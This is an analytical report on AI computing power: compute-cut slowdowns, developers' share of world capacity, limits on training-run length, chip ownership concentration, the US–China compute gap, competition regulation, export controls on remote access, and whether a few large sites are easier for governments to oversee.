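A later analysis estimates that if a leading AI developer's R&D compute fell by 90% and stayed at that level, the developer would take about six times as long to reach a given capability as it would if its compute had stayed constant throughout. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

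The slowdown is less than tenfold because software keeps improving. Right after the cut, training and progress both run at a tenth of their former speed. As researchers find better algorithms, each remaining chip does more useful work and progress partly recovers. The recovery is incomplete because the developer needs better software to make up for the missing chips, and better ideas are harder to find.

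With the same symbols as before, the slowdown works out as:

slowdown = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

For example, λ = 0.62 and β = 0.65 keep the ratio of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used. These values give an exponent of 1.27 ÷ 1.65, or 0.77, and a slowdown of about 5.9-fold. If new ideas got harder to find very quickly (a very large β), the slowdown would approach the full tenfold. If they never got harder to find (β = 0), it would be 10^0.62, or about fourfold.

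The six-fold figure comes from simulations with the AI Futures Model, which represents how AI research could speed up. The model, like the forecast of Whitfill and colleagues, assumes that experimental compute is the main bottleneck, so the figure isn't independent support for that forecast. The estimate of how much experiments matter comes partly from a poll of AI researchers. A real cut might also hurt more than the simulation suggests, because the simulation treats all training as one continuous run, whereas developers sometimes have to start again from scratch.

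### How long can the leading developers outgrow the industry?

Developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI calls the share they could still take "headroom". OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them.

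Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's capacity grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies' share of the world's computing capacity doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8 years, in late 2030. This result depends heavily on how fast the world's capacity grows. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for newly sold chips, the two companies would reach 80% around the end of 2028. They would probably have to slow down before reaching that share, since Google, Meta and others also want chips.

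Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's computing capacity, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

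This gives a physical reason to expect a slowdown like the one Whitfill and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's budget, at about the same time. Longer lead times for large projects would add to the slowdown. But progress would continue even with constant spending, because companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still find better methods.

Peak arithmetic speed may also understate how much useful work the chips can do. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents do much of the research, the growth in agent capacity may matter more.

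### Can developers just train for longer?

A developer short of chips can increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile.

Suppose a company wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting a month earlier gives it another month of computing, but commits it to older chips and algorithms. The best length is:

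longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (ln a + ln h)

Here *a* is the yearly improvement in algorithms, *h* is the yearly improvement in chips for the same price, and ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's estimates of 3-fold and 1.35-fold give 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the result would be under six months. Faster progress makes long runs less attractive because waiting for better methods brings larger gains.

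Epoch AI expects leading training runs to reach this limit on length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Without that contribution, training compute would grow three- to fourfold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used more chips at once.

The limit matters less for total R&D compute, because a shorter final training run frees the chips for experiments, which already take most of the R&D budget.

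### Comparison with the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves until they become superintelligent within a few years. In its compute forecast, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

That path implies about 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. By then companies had sold roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI, of which perhaps 16 million were installed and working, so the forecast was close. If the stock of chips sold keeps tripling each year, it will reach 100 million around the middle of 2027, about six months earlier than forecast.

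The *AI 2027* scenario also depends on AI speeding up research, and that too has been on schedule. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold speed-up in October 2026 would be several months ahead of the scenario. The same extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but it relies on METR's central estimate for a single company. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.4-fold, or came mostly from reinforcement learning, there is much less reason to expect the rest of the scenario to happen on that schedule.

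## Who controls the computing power?

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Owning chips is only one way to control computing power. OpenAI owns hardly any chips but may use more computing power for frontier AI than any other developer. Nvidia sells the chips that most of these companies depend on, and governments can regulate the data centers on their territory.

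| Kind of control | Who has the most | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Google | 25% of world capacity |
| Using chips to develop and run frontier models | OpenAI | 10–15% of working capacity |
| Designing chips | Nvidia | More than half of world capacity |
| Hosting chips | United States | 75% of performance in a 2025 sample |

The first three rows are for the end of 2025 and the last is for March 2025. Manufacturing is also highly concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the advanced chips.

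### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by customer, so Epoch AI estimates them. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. For example, analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88% of the total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue would be a little over 21% (19 ÷ 0.88). Epoch AI attributes about that share of Nvidia's AI chips to Microsoft, adjusted slightly because the biggest customers pay less per chip.

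Some of the shares are judgement calls. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its capital spending on Nvidia's chips during an AI boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

Google and Amazon each get all of the chips they design for themselves, which explains why Google is so far ahead. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Huawei's chips go to Chinese customers as a group.

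"Ownership" here loosely means control. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's, and that Hyperion will count as Meta's even though outside investors own most of it. Chips usually enter the total when their maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

Epoch AI has published different figures for the five companies' share. A newsletter item put the share at about two thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The difference is probably due to an error that Epoch AI corrected on 15 April 2026. It had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other", which made the world total about 5% too large. Removing the extra chips would raise the newsletter's figures to about 70% and 63%, close to the current ones. The error may not fully explain the difference, because the announcement of the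 ownership data, dated 6 April, already gave the share as "over 70%" before the correction.

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total. Most of the remainder probably belongs to specialist AI clouds. The largest of these, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centres. Governments outside the United States supported projects that made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those chips too.

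### Is ownership highly concentrated?

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results:

concentration index = (share of company 1)² + (share of company 2)² + …

Google's 25% contributes 625 points and Meta's 11 to 12% about 130. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have about 35% between them, which adds roughly 400 points if they split it evenly and 700 if they split it as unevenly as possible without any of them passing Google. The total is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,500. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

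Chip design is well above that line, because Nvidia has more than half of the market and so contributes over 2,500 points by itself. By this measure, the bottleneck is at Nvidia rather than among the companies that buy its chips.

For a developer trying to rent a gigawatt of computing capacity, the market is less competitive than the index suggests. Meta has no cloud business, Google needs many of its chips for itself, and customers have already reserved much of the other owners' capacity.

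### The United States and China

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 75% of total supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The American machines came to 850,000 H100e, the Chinese ones to 110,000 and those in the European Union to 50,000. The American lead over China is fivefold by share of performance and almost eightfold in H100e, probably because the shares are based on 16-bit arithmetic, while H100e includes the faster 8-bit arithmetic of newer chips.

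These shares come from a sample of 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. The sample includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The researchers think the national shares are still roughly right, because a separate estimate of China's total suggests they found 10 to 20% of Chinese capacity as well. They are less sure about the trend, because China's apparent rise to 40% in early 2022 may only reflect which machines they found.

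China's 15% share of the supercomputer sample is based on where the machines are located, while its 5% share of chip ownership is based on who bought the chips. The sample also leaves out nearly all of Google's chips, so it understates the American total.

#### One of China's largest sites

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives a more recent comparison. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and chip sales that the campus had 81,000 H100e, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 (3 to 13%). After Colossus 2's expansion in November 2026, the central estimate is 5.5% of its capacity.

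Horinger is limited by its chips, not its electricity supply. It had about 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 18% of what Colossus 2 had at the time. Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, while each of Nvidia's newest chips at Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 2.5. Horinger therefore gets only about 40% as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

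The size of a single site is weak evidence of a country's total computing capacity, and Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that may be as large as Horinger or slightly larger. But the national gap in chip production is also wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei.

#### Chips that China rents or smuggles

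Chinese companies can use more computing power than they own by renting it abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post story, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. All Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of about 1 million at the end of 2025, so counting only owned chips could understate China's access by half.

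Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers took over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That would close only a small fraction of China's gap with the American companies.

### What can each of them do with that control?

A cloud company can rent chips to a developer, invest in it and compete with it at the same time. Google does all three with Anthropic, competing through Gemini. When chips are short, every chip Google rents to Anthropic is one that Google's own researchers can't use. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI, and also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI doesn't control the chips Microsoft uses for those sales, and has received no share of the revenue since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026.

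Large tenants have leverage too. Oracle in particular would struggle to replace a customer as big as OpenAI.

Long contracts also protect developers from being cut off. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long terms. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX at the Colossus sites is riskier, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice and SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. But such a short notice period doesn't seem typical of the largest contracts.

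Nvidia's power comes from chip shortages, when its choice of whom to supply first can decide which company opens a data centre on time. Outsiders know little about how it makes that choice, but they can see that it uses its money to secure customers, as with its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

Nvidia also has a reason to help smaller cloud providers, because several of its biggest customers are designing chips to replace its own. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, customers outside the top five drove the growth in its data-centre revenue, which could be due to Nvidia's strategy or simply to demand. Even Google still depends on Nvidia, and one analyst claims that a shortage of TPUs has forced it to buy Nvidia's chips in large quantities.

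The American government has leverage over sites on its territory and over chips designed by American companies. It can restrict who buys those chips anywhere in the world, so a single licensing decision could change the balance between the United States and China more than years of Chinese factory building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Counting each H200 as one H100e, those exports would provide about three times the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

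### The argument that power will concentrate

The economic argument starts with the fixed costs of research and training. A developer pays these once, however many customers it has, so a developer with more customers pays less per customer.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing for research and training in the first half of 2026, roughly 40% of its revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend about four times its own revenue to match that. It could do so only with investors' money, and would need more each year as frontier models advanced, while Anthropic pays for its next round of chips from revenue.

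Scarcity puts small buyers at a further disadvantage. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Academic researchers had fallen behind much earlier. Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Researchers can still rent chips, but most can't afford to rent more than a few thousand, even briefly.

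If only a few companies can afford to keep developing the most advanced models, and AI comes to do much of the economy's work, those companies could charge high prices, favour their own products or refuse to serve competitors. A cloud company that also develops models would have the most to gain from doing so.

The political version of the argument is that governments and companies have always depended on many people, such as officials, soldiers and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. Whoever controls enough capable AI would need fewer of them.

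Governments have also become more dependent on private owners. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, companies' share of supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for Colossus 1. That dependence can give a company political influence, as when the Defense Department supported xAI in the lawsuit over its turbines.

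### Reasons to doubt it

High costs at the frontier don't keep competitors out for long if the same capability soon becomes cheap. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes $1 billion of computing to train would take about $170 million a year later. This helps followers reach last year's frontier, but they still have to pay full price and do their own research to reach the current one.

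Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence against a lasting monopoly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that these models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. They include models from China's DeepSeek, which Epoch AI considers not too far behind in quality. Chinese companies are therefore producing models fairly close to the frontier, though they own about a twentieth of the world's AI computing capacity.

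But open models depend on developers who are willing to give them away, and some followers may rely on copying, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. Users also need chips to run a downloaded model, so open weights weaken the developers' position more than data centre owners'.

Developers have also reduced their dependence on any single supplier. OpenAI once rented only from Microsoft but now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic, which already rented from Amazon and Google, has added CoreWeave and SpaceX. This makes it harder for one cloud company to dictate terms, though the two developers are increasingly renting from the same companies.

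New owners can appear quickly, as xAI did with Colossus. CoreWeave probably owned more computing capacity than xAI at the end of 2025, and there are dozens of smaller specialist clouds. Ownership has still become more concentrated, with the five hyperscalers' share rising by eight percentage points in less than two years.

How much this matters depends largely on how much a leader can gain from being a few months ahead. If AI progress stays at its recent pace, followers catch up before the leader can do much with its advantage. But if AI speeds up AI research, a leader with more chips could pull further ahead in those months, and cheap copies of older models would give the others little protection.

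### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder for the AI developers in them to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power.

European authorities have gone further, mainly on switching between cloud providers. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Microsoft to make it easier for customers to change providers or use several at once. Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026) reported that both companies had already cut their switching fees.

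In December the European Commission ordered AWS and Microsoft to bring their cloud services in line with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on dominant technology platforms. The Commission said proprietary technical features were locking customers in (Woollacott, 2026, *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*).

These measures should help an ordinary business that keeps its data in one cloud and wants to leave. They do less for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already use several clouds, and their main difficulty is finding a provider with enough spare chips. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) is even less relevant, since it would give Microsoft a special regulatory status for its business software.

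### Controls on who may use the chips

The strongest government action on computing power comes from American national security policy. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years the ban didn't cover Chinese companies that rented the same chips in other countries.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

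On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that took effect immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licences because the chips could end up elsewhere. The forecast of 2.8 million H100e of rented Chinese capacity came out three weeks before the rule and may now be too high.

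The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China.

### Are a few large sites easier to oversee?

Concentration helps regulators by leaving them fewer companies to deal with. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total size of their infrastructure. Such a rule would cover about 71% of the world's capacity even if it applied only to the five hyperscalers. The largest sites are also impossible to hide from satellites, so inspectors could check part of what the companies reported.

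But the size of a site doesn't show who is using it or for what. The data centres that served Megaspeed's customers were ordinary buildings in friendly countries, and only the rental records could show that the users were Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The November rule is a step towards that, though it depends on data centre operators answering honestly.

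Monitoring only the largest sites would also miss smaller training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 25,000 H100s running at 35% of full speed could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks, and Colossus 1 alone has eleven times the capacity of those chips. A developer could also split a run across several sites.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, especially in China. Chinese organisations stopped submitting machines to the main public ranking of supercomputers in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese sites because someone had removed Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports or replaced them with malware.

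Oversight through a few companies would also give governments a way to control who gets computing power. An official who can require a cloud company to report a customer may also be able to make it cut that customer off. The concentration that makes oversight practical could therefore help a government keep AI for itself or deny it to its opponents, unless courts and legislators limited how officials used that power.
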